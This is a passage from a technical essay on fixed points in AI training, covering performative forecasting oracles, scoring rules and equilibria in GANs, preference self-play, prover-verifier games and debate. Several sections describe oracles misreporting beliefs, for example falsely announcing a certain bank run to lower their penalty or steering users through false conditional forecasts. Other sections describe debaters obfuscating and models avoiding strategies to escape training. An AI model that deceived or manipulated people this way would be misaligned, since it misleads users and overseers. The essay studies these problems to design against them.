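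*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple version of the problem. The oracle reports a probability p for some event. Its belief about the event, given that it has made this report, is f(p), where f is the oracle's own estimate of the response map. The report is honest if it is a fixed point, f(p) = p.

Their main example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast, and the probability of a run is

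f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The subtracted product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these three forecasts come true. As with the startup's three forecasts, the slope of f at each one determines whether repeated updating converges to it. The slope at 0.1 is 1 − 1.5 × (0.1 − 0.6) × (0.1 − 0.9) = 0.4.

| Honest forecast | Slope of f | Repeated updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Arrives here from any start below 0.6 |
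| 0.6 | 1.225 | Moves away, unless it starts at exactly 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | Arrives here from any start above 0.6 |

Forecasts that start at 0.5 fall to 0.476, 0.446, 0.410 and so on down to 0.1, while those that start at 0.7 rise to 0.718, 0.738 and so on up to 0.9. A small difference in the first forecast can therefore determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

This example has many honest answers. Whether a question has an honest answer depends on f, but whether an oracle gives one also depends on how its designers score and train it.

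### When an honest answer exists

For a single yes-or-no event, Tarski's theorem allows f to jump upward, as it would if depositors suddenly panicked when the forecast passed 50%. Only a downward jump, like the one in the hospital example, can rule out an honest answer.

An oracle's uncertainty can smooth out such a jump. Oesterheld and colleagues define f as the oracle's belief, averaged over everything it does not know. Suppose it knows that the city has a threshold but thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Then f falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 over that range, with slope −3, and f(0.5) = 0.5, so a report of 0.5 honestly states the oracle's belief. Someone who knew the threshold would still put the chance of a shortage at 0.8 or 0.2. Honesty in this sense requires continuity only in the oracle's beliefs, but a fixed point that depends on the oracle's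 ignorance is a poor guide for anyone who could find out more.

Tarski's theorem does not help when there are more than two outcomes. The probabilities must sum to one, so raising one means lowering another, and no forecast is at least as high as a different one in every entry. Suppose an election has three candidates, Ann, Bea and Cleo. If the oracle ranks Ann first, Ann and Bea each win with probability ½. If it ranks Bea first, Bea and Cleo do, and if it ranks Cleo first, Cleo and Ann do. When two candidates are level at the top, voters treat Bea as leading Ann, Cleo as leading Bea, and Ann as leading Cleo. If all three are level, they treat Ann as the leader. Ranking a candidate first never hurts her chances compared with ranking a rival first, so the response is, if anything, self-fulfilling. But the only forecasts that could come true are the three two-way ties, and each of them produces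 a different tie, so no honest forecast exists.

An oracle that must answer "yes" or "no" may have no correct answer, even when an honest numerical forecast exists. The mild city, whose response is R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, has an honest forecast of 0.4. Suppose the oracle can say only whether a shortage is more likely than not, and the city treats "yes" as a forecast of 1 and "no" as a forecast of 0. The probability of a shortage is then 0.1 after "yes" and 0.6 after "no", so both answers are wrong. The continuity of R does not guarantee a correct answer here, because the two allowed answers, like any finite set of more than one, do not form a convex set.

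An oracle that must choose from a list of answers can still get close to a fixed point if the list is fine enough. If the response is continuous and its slope never exceeds K in size, the whole percentage nearest to a fixed point is off by at most (1 + K)/2 percentage points. If the answers form a finite ordered scale, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, Tarski's theorem guarantees an exact fixed point because the scale is a complete lattice. Neither argument covers an oracle that chooses among a few unordered explanations or recommendations.

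The same difference appears when the forecast concerns a single agent who hears it. If an observer may only name one of the agent's two possible actions, the agent can always take the other. *Fixed points and free will* considers announcing a probability for each action instead. At least one such announcement will match the agent's actual probabilities if those probabilities vary continuously with what the agent hears. Without continuity, an accurate announcement is not guaranteed even when the observer uses probabilities.

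### What a score rewards

Forecasters commonly receive a score that depends on their report and the outcome. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of the report p when the true probability is q. The scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every q, S(p, q) is highest only at p = q. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models both have this property. Under such a rule, an honest report maximizes the expected score as long as q is fixed, but here q is f(p), which changes with the report.

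With squared error, the expected penalty for reporting p is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures how far the report is from the oracle's belief. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is smallest when f(p) is near 0 or 1. An oracle that minimises the whole expression will accept some inaccuracy in exchange for a more predictable event.

In the bank example, the honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected penalty of 0.09. If the oracle instead announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 0.946 and the expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest available. An oracle that only minimized its expected penalty would therefore announce a certain run, even though it did not believe the run was certain and could have truthfully announced a 10% risk. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for false certainty has no upper limit, but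 the best report is still about 0.97, which leads to a run with probability 0.94.

Having only one honest answer does not solve this. The coin whose bias depended on the prediction had only one stable model, yet a more extreme prediction scored better. Calculus shows why this is typical. The slope of the expected penalty is

2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p),

where f′ is the slope of f. At an honest report the first term is zero, so the slope of the penalty is zero only if p = ½ or f′(p) = 0. At any other honest report between 0 and 1, the oracle can improve its score by shading the truth a little. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes and any twice differentiable, strictly proper rule. If chance picks a smooth f from a distribution that is sufficiently spread out, then with probability one no report in the interior is both honest and optimal.

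Setting the slope of the expected score to zero also shows how dishonest the best-scoring report can be. If that report p is between 0 and 1, the gap between it and the resulting probability, p − f(p), equals (p − ½)f′(p), so the error is at most half the steepest slope of f. The same limit holds if the best report is 0 or 1. For example, if changing the forecast changes the probability by at most a fifth as much, the best-scoring report is off by at most 10 percentage points. For other scoring rules, the limit is the steepest slope of f multiplied by a factor that depends on the rule.

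Oesterheld and colleagues also computed optimal reports numerically. For straight-line responses to a yes-or-no forecast, the worst errors reach the theoretical limit for all slopes up to 0.5. They then generated random linear responses with five possible outcomes. In the 948 cases that finished computing, the optimal report was on average 0.100 from the oracle's belief and 0.152 from the fixed point. These averages depend on how the random responses were drawn, so they do not show how much a real oracle would gain by misreporting.

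A better scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. For any limit on the slope of f and any tolerance, some strictly proper rule makes every optimal report accurate to within that tolerance. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such a rule, in which the penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially with p. When the slope is at most 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, the penalty is about 130,000 times as large near 2/3 as near 1/2. An AI trained on this rule might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and hardly at all near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalties vary to a similarly extreme degree under every rule that achieves the same accuracy. Their rule also makes the oracle prefer some honest answers to others. In the bank example, the oracle prefers the forecast of 0.9 if the designers label a run as outcome 1, and 0.1 if they label it as outcome 2.

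With three or more outcomes, no such rule exists. For every proper scoring rule, some response within the slope limit leads to a minimum error roughly proportional to that limit when the limit is small. All the responses involved are continuous and have fixed points, so jumps are not the cause.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

The incentive to misreport arises because the oracle can improve its score by changing f(p). Treutlein and Hudson, in work that became an appendix to the scoring-rule paper, study oracles that adjust the report while treating the resulting probability as given. In machine learning this is called a stop-gradient, because the training procedure holds f(p) constant when it computes how the score changes with p. The slope of the squared penalty is then 2(p − f(p)), which is zero exactly at honest reports. Honest reports therefore correspond to the stable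 models of the retraining loop, and score-maximising reports to the optimal ones.

Whether training reaches an honest report depends on how it updates. Replacing p with f(p) converges from nearby if the slope of f at the fixed point is strictly between −1 and 1. Small gradient steps need only a slope below 1, so they can converge even when the response is steep and self-defeating. For the oracle that is unsure of the city's threshold, f has slope −3 around the honest report of 0.5. Starting from 0.51, full updates give 0.47, 0.59 and 0.23, and end up alternating between 0.8 and 0.2. Updates that go only a tenth of the way give 0.506, then 0.5036, and approach 0.5. Palacio-Vera finds a similar pattern in a population that tends to do the opposite of what it expects others to do. If people correct their whole forecast error each time, behaviour oscillates forever, but it settles if they correct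 only part of it.

Neither method reaches 0.6 in the bank example, where the slope exceeds 1. Small steps lead to 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where training starts. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than letting the oracle choose, since the outcome is then settled by accident rather than by optimisation. But nothing steers training towards the better outcome either.

If f has a downward jump and no fixed point, ignoring the influence cannot make an oracle honest. With the original hospital threshold, small steps raise the forecast whenever it is at or below 0.5 and lower it whenever it is above. The forecast ends up hovering around 0.5, and the true probability is 0.8 about half the time and 0.2 the other half. These forecasts are right on average, but each is off by about 0.3.

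Ordinary supervised training includes the stop-gradient by default, because the update treats the outcome as fixed when comparing it with the forecast. Reinforcement learning on the same score does not, because it favours reports that scored higher, including those that did so by changing the outcome. Even when each training method ignores influence, engineers can reward it without noticing if they compare several methods and keep the one with the lowest total loss on live forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes other ways a model can come to influence outcomes. The model may internally search for the report with the best expected score, or it may learn from historical data that good scores matter and then learn, once deployed, that it can affect them.

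Hudson's remedy avoids the fixed-point problem by having the oracle give a separate forecast for each action its users might take. In the hospital example, it can report a 0.2 chance of a shortage if the city takes precautions and a 0.8 chance if it doesn't. Both forecasts remain correct after publication, despite the jump, as long as they affect the hospitals only through the city's decision.

But the oracle can still gain by steering that decision. Suppose the users want an outcome that has probability 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under another. Under the logarithmic score, an honest oracle's expected score is −0.69, because the users choose the first action. If the oracle falsely reports that the outcome has probability 0.2 under the first action, the users choose the second, and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56. Hudson proposes asking at least two predictors and giving each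 one its own score minus the average score of the others. A predictor then gains no net advantage from a more predictable outcome, since it raises the others' scores as well. When the predictors all know the true probabilities and users act on the most favourable forecast, every equilibrium leads to the action that the users prefer.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events. He tries to remove the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers, which a capable system could use to bring about whichever outcome suited it. He rejects asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because somebody will read it, and the answer would then describe the wrong world. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined completely by a rule fixed in advance.

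For every set C of numbers between 0 and 1, let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports C. Let f(∅) be the probability if it gives no answer. Heitzig calls C strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The condition considers readers who narrow the answer C down to some part C′ and act on that part alone. Whichever part they choose, the resulting probability must belong to C, and every member of C must result from some such choice. Requiring only that f(C) belongs to C would be too weak. The whole interval from 0 to 1 always passes that test, and in the bank example {0.1} and {0.9} would pass too, so the oracle would again have to choose between answers.

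Let F(C) be the set on the right-hand side of the condition. Enlarging C adds subsets C′, so F(C) never loses elements, however irregular f is. Sets of probabilities form a complete lattice under inclusion, so Tarski's theorem gives F a least fixed point, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set. The oracle reports that set. If its answers have no influence, the set contains just the true probability.

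This gives even the hospital question an answer. Suppose the city takes precautions whenever the reported set contains a number above one half, and does nothing if it hears no answer. Starting from the empty set, F first gives {0.8}, since 0.8 is the probability when the city hears no answer. Reporting {0.8} would make the city take precautions, which would lower the probability to 0.2, so the next set is {0.2, 0.8}. Reporting any subset of this set leads to a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, so the process stops there. When the oracle reports {0.2, 0.8}, the city takes precautions and the probability is 0.2, which is in the set.

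The answer is true, but a hospital manager who reads it can't tell whether a shortage is likely. Heitzig's startup example shows how much information can be lost this way. If the oracle gives no answer, the startup has a 0.4 chance of success. The smallest self-consistent set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It includes the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.1 but not those of 0.8 and 0.9, so the founder would not learn from it that better outcomes were possible. Heitzig also defines a larger set that must include every self-fulfilling forecast, but here it runs from 0.10 to 0.90. Both rules leave the oracle no discretion, but the designers have to choose between them.

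If the oracle may report only intervals, its answer is often easy to interpret. Suppose that the response to single-number forecasts is continuous and never decreasing, and that reporting an interval never produces a result outside the range that the numbers in it would produce. Then the answer runs from the probability without any forecast to the fixed point that repeated updating would reach from there. In the bank example, the oracle answers 0.1 to 0.3 if the chance of a run without a forecast is 0.3, and 0.7 to 0.9 if that chance is 0.7.

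Continuity matters for computing the set, although the proof that the set exists did not need it. Applying F repeatedly to the empty set produces a growing sequence of finite sets, which may approach values that none of them contains. Heitzig therefore restricts answers to closed sets and adds these limits. If f is continuous, so that small changes to the reported set have small effects, the resulting set is the required answer. Otherwise, the process may have to restart from that set, possibly many times.

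Rounding makes the computation finite. If the oracle may report only intervals whose endpoints are whole percentages, and always rounds outwards, the interval can grow only about a hundred times. Heitzig proves that the rounded answer is self-consistent to within a margin that shrinks as the precision rises. The rounded answer may still be much wider than the exact one if f jumps. Suppose the probability of a shortage is 0.503 unless the reported set contains a number above 0.505, in which case it is 0.2. The exact answer is 0.503 alone. Rounding outwards gives the interval from 0.50 to 0.51, which contains numbers above 0.505. The probability is then 0.2, so the oracle has to widen the interval to run from 0.20 to 0.51.

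The oracle also needs values of f for answers it never gives. If the endpoints are whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible intervals, and computing the answer may require estimating how people would react to each one. An outcome follows only the interval the oracle reports, and Heitzig leaves open how it should learn about the others.

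## Nash equilibria in games used to train models

An oracle's designers can only estimate how the public will respond to a forecast. In several training methods, the response comes instead from a second model that is learning at the same time. Each model's best strategy then depends on the other's, and a fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other.

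| Training game | Players | What designers hope for at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | A generator makes images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones | Generated images have the same distribution as real ones |
| Debate | Two models argue for their answers, and a human judge picks the winner | Honest answers win |
| Prover–verifier game | A prover argues for an answer, and a weaker but trusted verifier decides whether to accept it | The verifier accepts true claims and never false ones |
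| Preference self-play | Two policies answer the same prompt, and people choose the better response | No other policy's responses win more than half the time |

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate and hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. They also hoped that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would find approximate equilibria. The first hope is trivially fulfilled if the game has no equilibrium, so it matters whether one exists.

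### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

Nash's theorem covers games with finitely many players, each of whom has finitely many pure strategies. A player using a mixed strategy picks a pure strategy at random, with probabilities the player has chosen. The proof consists of checking the conditions of Kakutani's theorem.

1. A player with m pure strategies chooses m non-negative probabilities that sum to one. The possible choices form a closed, bounded and convex set, and so do the joint choices of all players.
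2. A player's expected payoff adds up the payoffs of all combinations of pure strategies, each multiplied by its probability. It is continuous in all the probabilities, and linear in the player's own.
3. If two mixed strategies are both best replies to the other players, linearity makes every average of them a best reply too. So each player's best replies form a convex set.
4. Because payoffs are continuous, the best-reply map is upper hemicontinuous, as in the proof that stable models exist.
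5. By Kakutani's theorem, some combination of mixed strategies is a best reply to itself, which is a Nash equilibrium.

A finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies however irregular its pure-strategy payoffs are, because mixing makes the strategy sets convex and the expected payoffs continuous.

Irving Glicksberg's *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952) extended the result to games in which each player's pure strategies form a compact set and the payoffs are continuous. These games have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are now probability distributions over the compact set. Two distributions count as close if they give nearly the same average for every continuous function. The payoffs must be continuous so that close distributions give nearly the same expected payoffs.

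Neither theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses x and the other chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and the first wants to maximise (x − y)² and the second to minimise it. The minimiser's best reply is always y = x. But if y = x, the maximiser gains by moving to the farther end of the interval, so no pure equilibrium exists. The payoffs are continuous and the strategy sets are convex, but the maximiser's payoff is convex in x, whereas the standard theorem for pure equilibria requires it to be concave. As a result, the maximiser's best reply jumps from 1 to 0 as y rises past ½. At y = ½, the only best replies are 0 and 1.

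The mixed equilibrium has the minimiser choose ½ and the maximiser choose 0 or 1 with equal probability. Against y = ½, no x earns more than ¼. Against the coin toss, a minimiser who chooses y loses

½y² + ½(1 − y)² = ¼ + (y − ½)²,

which is at least ¼. The value of the game is therefore ¼.

Gradient training does not find this mixture. If x starts at 0.6 and y at 0.5, and both follow their gradients at the same speed, x rises to 1 and y follows it until the payoff is almost zero. The maximiser could then gain almost 1 by jumping to 0, but the gradient contains no information about that gain.

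### When the strategies are networks

The weights of a network already form a convex set without mixing, but averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour. Let r(t) equal t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, and consider networks of the form r(ax) + r(bx). The network computes the absolute value of x both when a = 1 and b = −1 and when a = −1 and b = 1. Averaging these two settings gives a = b = 0, and the output is then zero for every input. A payoff can therefore be high at two settings of the weights and low halfway between them, so the theorem for pure equilibria does not apply.

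Mixed equilibria exist under mild conditions. Glicksberg's theorem guarantees one if the weights are bounded and the payoffs vary continuously with them. Computers store each weight with finite precision, so a network of a given size has only finitely many possible settings. This makes the game finite, and Nash's theorem then applies even if the payoffs are discontinuous. But the equilibrium it guarantees is a probability distribution over entire networks, and training usually produces one network per player.

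Some methods come closer to producing a mixture. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) studies players who learn from repeated play with low regret, meaning that in hindsight they could have gained little by acting differently. The record of their joint play approaches at least a weak kind of equilibrium, in which players' choices may be correlated, but their latest pair of strategies may not. Using the equilibrium would mean keeping many past networks and drawing one at random.

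### Missing equilibria in adversarial networks

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that several standard GANs can lack a pure equilibrium. In one case, simple enough to check by hand, the real data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ > 1. The generator turns standard normal noise z into wz + u, with w between −1 and 1. The discriminator gives each number a score using a function D, whose slope must stay between −1 and 1. The discriminator maximises the average score of the real data minus the average score of the generated data, and the generator minimises this difference.

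In any equilibrium of such a zero-sum game, the generator must do as well as it can against the discriminator's best reply. That requires u = 0 and w = 1 or −1, which brings its output closest to the data. The data are still more spread out than the output, so the discriminator's best score is D(x) = |x|, up to a constant. But the generator can then raise its output's average score by changing u, which shifts all the output to one side, so no pure equilibrium exists.

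Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the direction of the mismatch. If σ is below 1 and the generator cannot make its output less spread out than z, the best score is −|x|. The generator then does best by staying at u = 0, which is an equilibrium. An equilibrium also exists whenever the generator can reproduce the data exactly, because if it does so and the discriminator scores everything equally, neither player can gain by changing. Farnia and Ozdaglar point out that designers seldom want this, since a generator that reproduces its training sample has memorised it. Common training methods limit the generator in ways that prevent exact reproduction.

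Their results concern pure strategies, but the worked example has a mixed equilibrium in which the generator keeps w = 1 and draws u from a normal distribution with variance σ² − 1. Its output then matches the data exactly, and the discriminator can do no better than a constant score. Each value of u is a different generator, so this equilibrium mixes infinitely many generators.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard kinds of GAN on two image datasets for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective this way. In all six experiments, its objective improved rapidly while its images became useless. The trained generator-discriminator pairs were therefore not equilibria, although the test cannot show whether an equilibrium existed elsewhere.

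As a substitute they propose the proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator D adjust to the generator G before anyone counts the payoff V. They replace V(G, D) by

the largest value, over all discriminators D′, of V(G, D′) − (λ/2)‖D′ − D‖²,

and look for a Nash equilibrium of the new game. A very large λ prevents any adjustment and gives back the original game. With λ = 0 the discriminator adjusts freely, so the generator in effect commits first, as the leader does in a Stackelberg equilibrium. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) notes that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists under mild continuity assumptions. Other researchers use a local version called a local minimax point, which compares each strategy only with nearby ones.

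For positive λ, convexity becomes necessary again. Farnia and Ozdaglar's existence theorem for one type of GAN assumes that the discriminators that are optimal against some generator form a convex set. In the (x − y)² game, the maximiser's best replies are only 0 and 1, which do not form a convex set, and no proximal equilibrium exists for any λ above zero. In practice the idea worked fairly well. When Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the freezing test with λ = 0.1, the new objective changed little and the images kept their quality. Training on that type of objective also raised a standard image-quality score in all four comparisons, for example from 5.12 to 5.72.

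### Self-play on human preferences

Companies commonly train language models by fitting a reward to human comparisons and then maximising it. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. This objective still makes sense when preferences form a cycle. In their example, three people each rank three responses consistently, but two of the three prefer the first to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Each response loses to another, so the equilibrium policy chooses each with probability ⅓. According to *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an equilibrium must be mixed whenever no response is preferred by a majority to each of the others.

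The existence proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. A policy is a list of response probabilities for each prompt, and its chance of winning is linear in these probabilities. Munos and colleagues also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty is τ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It makes each player's objective strictly concave in its own probabilities, which leaves exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always.

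Munos and colleagues argue that this equilibrium is also less sensitive to who the raters are. In their example, three types of people have preferences that form a cycle, and the first type makes up ⅓ − ε of the population. The Nash policy without a penalty gives the three responses with probabilities ⅓ + ε/2, ⅓ + ε/2 and ⅓ − ε, which change smoothly with ε. A policy that maximises a fitted reward always gives the first response if ε is slightly positive and always gives the second if ε is slightly negative.

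This smoothness depends on the circle. With only two responses, the unpenalised Nash policy always gives the response the majority prefers, so it jumps when the majority changes. The penalty makes this change continuous, but it can still be steep. If a share p of people prefer the first response and the reference policy gives both equally often, the equilibrium probability of the first response divided by that of the second is e raised to the power (p − ½)/τ. With τ = 0.01, the probability of the first response rises from 0.7% to 99.3% as p goes from 0.45 to 0.55.

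This existence result, like those for performative reinforcement learning, covers only policies that can set each probability separately. For such policies, Munos and colleagues also give an algorithm whose latest policy converges to the equilibrium, so there is no need to store earlier ones. Their experiments on text summarisation used neural networks, to which neither proof applies.

### Hard verdicts

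A debate judge who only names a winner makes the payoff discontinuous, since changing one word may reverse the verdict. A Nash equilibrium still exists if debaters choose from a finite set of statements, as they do when there is a word limit, because their expected payoffs are continuous in the probabilities of the statements. The discontinuity matters when players choose from a continuum, such as the weights of a network that always outputs its top-scoring text.

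Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe showed in *On a Game Without a Value* (1957) that mixing may not be enough in such cases. Two players choose x and y between 0 and 1. The second player wins if y is above x by less than ½, the players draw if y = x or y = x + ½, and the first player wins otherwise. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The first player can guarantee an average score of ⅓ by choosing 0, ½ or 1 with probability ⅓ each, and no strategy guarantees more. The second player can hold that average to 3/7 by choosing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and no strategy holds it lower. An equilibrium would require these two numbers to be equal, so none exists, even approximately.

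Finite precision restores an equilibrium, but its value depends on how choices are rounded. Suppose one player can choose only multiples of a small step that divides ¼ evenly, while the other can also choose the midpoints between these multiples. The value is ⅓ if the second player has the midpoints and 3/7 if the first player does, however small the step. The player with the midpoints has an advantage because they can choose a number below ½ that is above all of the opponent's choices below ½.

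Economists have found conditions that rule out such games. *The Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Economic Games* (Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, 1986) allows payoffs to jump where players' choices are tied to each other, as when two firms set the same price. Roughly, the total payoff must not drop suddenly at such a point, and each player must be able to get almost as much by moving slightly to one side. Sion and Wolfe's game violates the second requirement at x = y = 1, where both players draw but either would lose by moving down even slightly. Philip Reny's condition in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (1999) is more general. Wherever the players are not in equilibrium, some player must have a strategy that earns more than the payoff there, or than any limit of payoffs nearby, even if the others change their strategies slightly.

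Leo Simon and William Zame's *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules* (1990) instead treats the payoffs at the jumps as part of the solution, and proves that some way of settling the ties gives an equilibrium. In Sion and Wolfe's game, awarding the tie at x = y = 1 to the first player is enough. But the first player can then always win by playing x = 1, whatever y is. Anyone who repaired a judge's rule this way would have to defend the new verdict on its merits.

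Games with several stages can lack a subgame-perfect equilibrium even when payoffs are continuous. *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (He and Sun, 2015) describes an example by Harris, Reny and Robson in which two players move simultaneously in each of two stages. The game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, which would require the players to be in equilibrium after every possible first stage. Harris, Reny and Robson showed that such an equilibrium exists if all players see a random signal between stages. He and Sun show that chance events within the game can serve the same purpose if no single outcome of those events has positive probability.

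### Players who forget

In Nash's theorem, a player may pick a complete plan at random before the game starts and follow it throughout. A player who acts several times could instead randomise separately at each step. The two methods are equivalent for players who remember everything they have seen and done, as Harold Kuhn proved, but not for players who forget.

Suppose a player presses one of two buttons, forgets which, and then presses again. The player wins 1 if both presses are of the same button and the opponent has not secretly disabled it. If the player presses left with probability p the first time and q the second, the chance of winning is pq when the right button is disabled and (1 − p)(1 − q) when the left one is. The smaller of these is never more than ¼. But whatever probabilities the opponent uses, pressing one of the buttons twice wins at least half the time. The player can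 therefore guarantee only ¼, while the opponent cannot hold the player below ½, so no equilibrium exists. If the player could toss a coin at the start and remember the result, there would be an equilibrium with value ½.

Philipp Wichardt's *Existence of Nash Equilibria in Finite Extensive Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2008) gives a counterexample to the existence of equilibria when players forget. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for an equilibrium to exist in two-player games where players forget only their own actions, and proves that related computational problems are NP-hard. According to *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014), Reinhard Selten thought games with forgetful players should be rejected as badly specified models. Such forgetting is common in AI systems, since two calls to a language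 model share no memory unless someone passes the earlier text along. Giving both calls the same random seed would let them coordinate their random choices, as a player who remembered a coin toss could.

In preference games over whole conversations, the model can read the earlier turns, so randomising at each step can produce the same distribution of conversations as choosing a whole policy at random at the start. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a Nash equilibrium exists using a weaker form of concavity. This requires only that, for any two policies and any weights, some third policy does at least as well against every opponent as the weighted average of the two policies' payoffs.

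### Provers and verifiers

Even where equilibria exist, some may be useless. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares eight versions of a game meant to produce a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. The versions differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the question.

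If the players commit simultaneously before seeing the question, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some worthless protocols. For example, if the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends noise, neither gains by changing strategy alone. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to exploit anything the prover's messages reveal, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier sees the question before committing, it can commit to one answer regardless of the prover's messages, which makes the prover irrelevant. The equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols only when the verifier commits first and sees the question afterwards.

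That result assumes that the verifier has a complete and sound strategy available, so it cannot be used to show that one exists. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for language models, assuming that provers can use any deterministic map from problems to solutions. A network of fixed size cannot represent every such map. For games with several provers, *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) shows that valid protocols correspond to approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers share a source of randomness.

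### Debate

The original debate game has an equilibrium without mixed strategies if the debaters take turns, see everything said so far and know how the judge decides. With finitely many possible statements, we can find the best last statement for every possible transcript, then the best second-to-last, and so on back to the start. Irving and colleagues still speak of Nash equilibria, partly because a network of limited capacity may be unable to respond differently to every transcript, and so plays as if some of what has been said were hidden from it.

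Whether honesty wins depends on further assumptions. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and their formal result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps but must be able to write out the full argument. In shorter debates, which examine one part of an argument at a time, a dishonest debater can obfuscate by splitting a false claim into many parts, so that neither debater can find the false one.

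*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob assigns them probabilities, and Alice then picks a subclaim for further debate. The paper's theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice commits first. The strategy sets are finite, so Alice can compare the outcomes of all her options, and an equilibrium exists without any continuity or convexity.

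Making the equilibrium honest requires a condition much like continuity. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion follows the majority, ρ is 4. If the conclusion requires all of q subclaims to be true, ρ is q. (The first version of the proof was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities. A revision in July 2026 corrected the error.) If, on all but a very small fraction of questions, Alice can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable, then she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every sufficiently precise equilibrium. With d levels of subclaims, "sufficiently precise" means that neither player can gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy. For ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 10, that is about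 two billionths, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. It is hard to see how anyone could verify this for a trained model.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes honesty a dominant strategy. The best strategy then doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so no fixed-point theorem is needed. Bob wins at once if Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If Alice is wrong, each pick lands on a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, so a debate with d levels exposes her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. At ρ = 4 and d = 10, this bound is about one in a million, so the debate has to be repeated millions of times. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Alice also loses if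 she is honest but has only sensitive arguments, such as one that relies on a majority of 50 studies out of 99.

None of these theorems shows that training will find the honest strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn the judge's rule from yes-or-no verdicts. In some cases adversarial debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperative ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The judge's errors can also multiply. For every d above 1, there are problems where the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to d times k when the judge gives wrong verdicts in k rounds.

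*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. The first item is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. A model could prevent this by never trying certain strategies, so that training cannot reinforce them. One suggested check is to freeze Alice, keep training Bob, and see whether Alice's reward falls. Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiment on GANs worked the same way. If the reward falls, the models were not in equilibrium, but if it doesn't, Bob's training may just have failed to find the winning reply. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees on this point.

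## Agents whose environment responds to their policy

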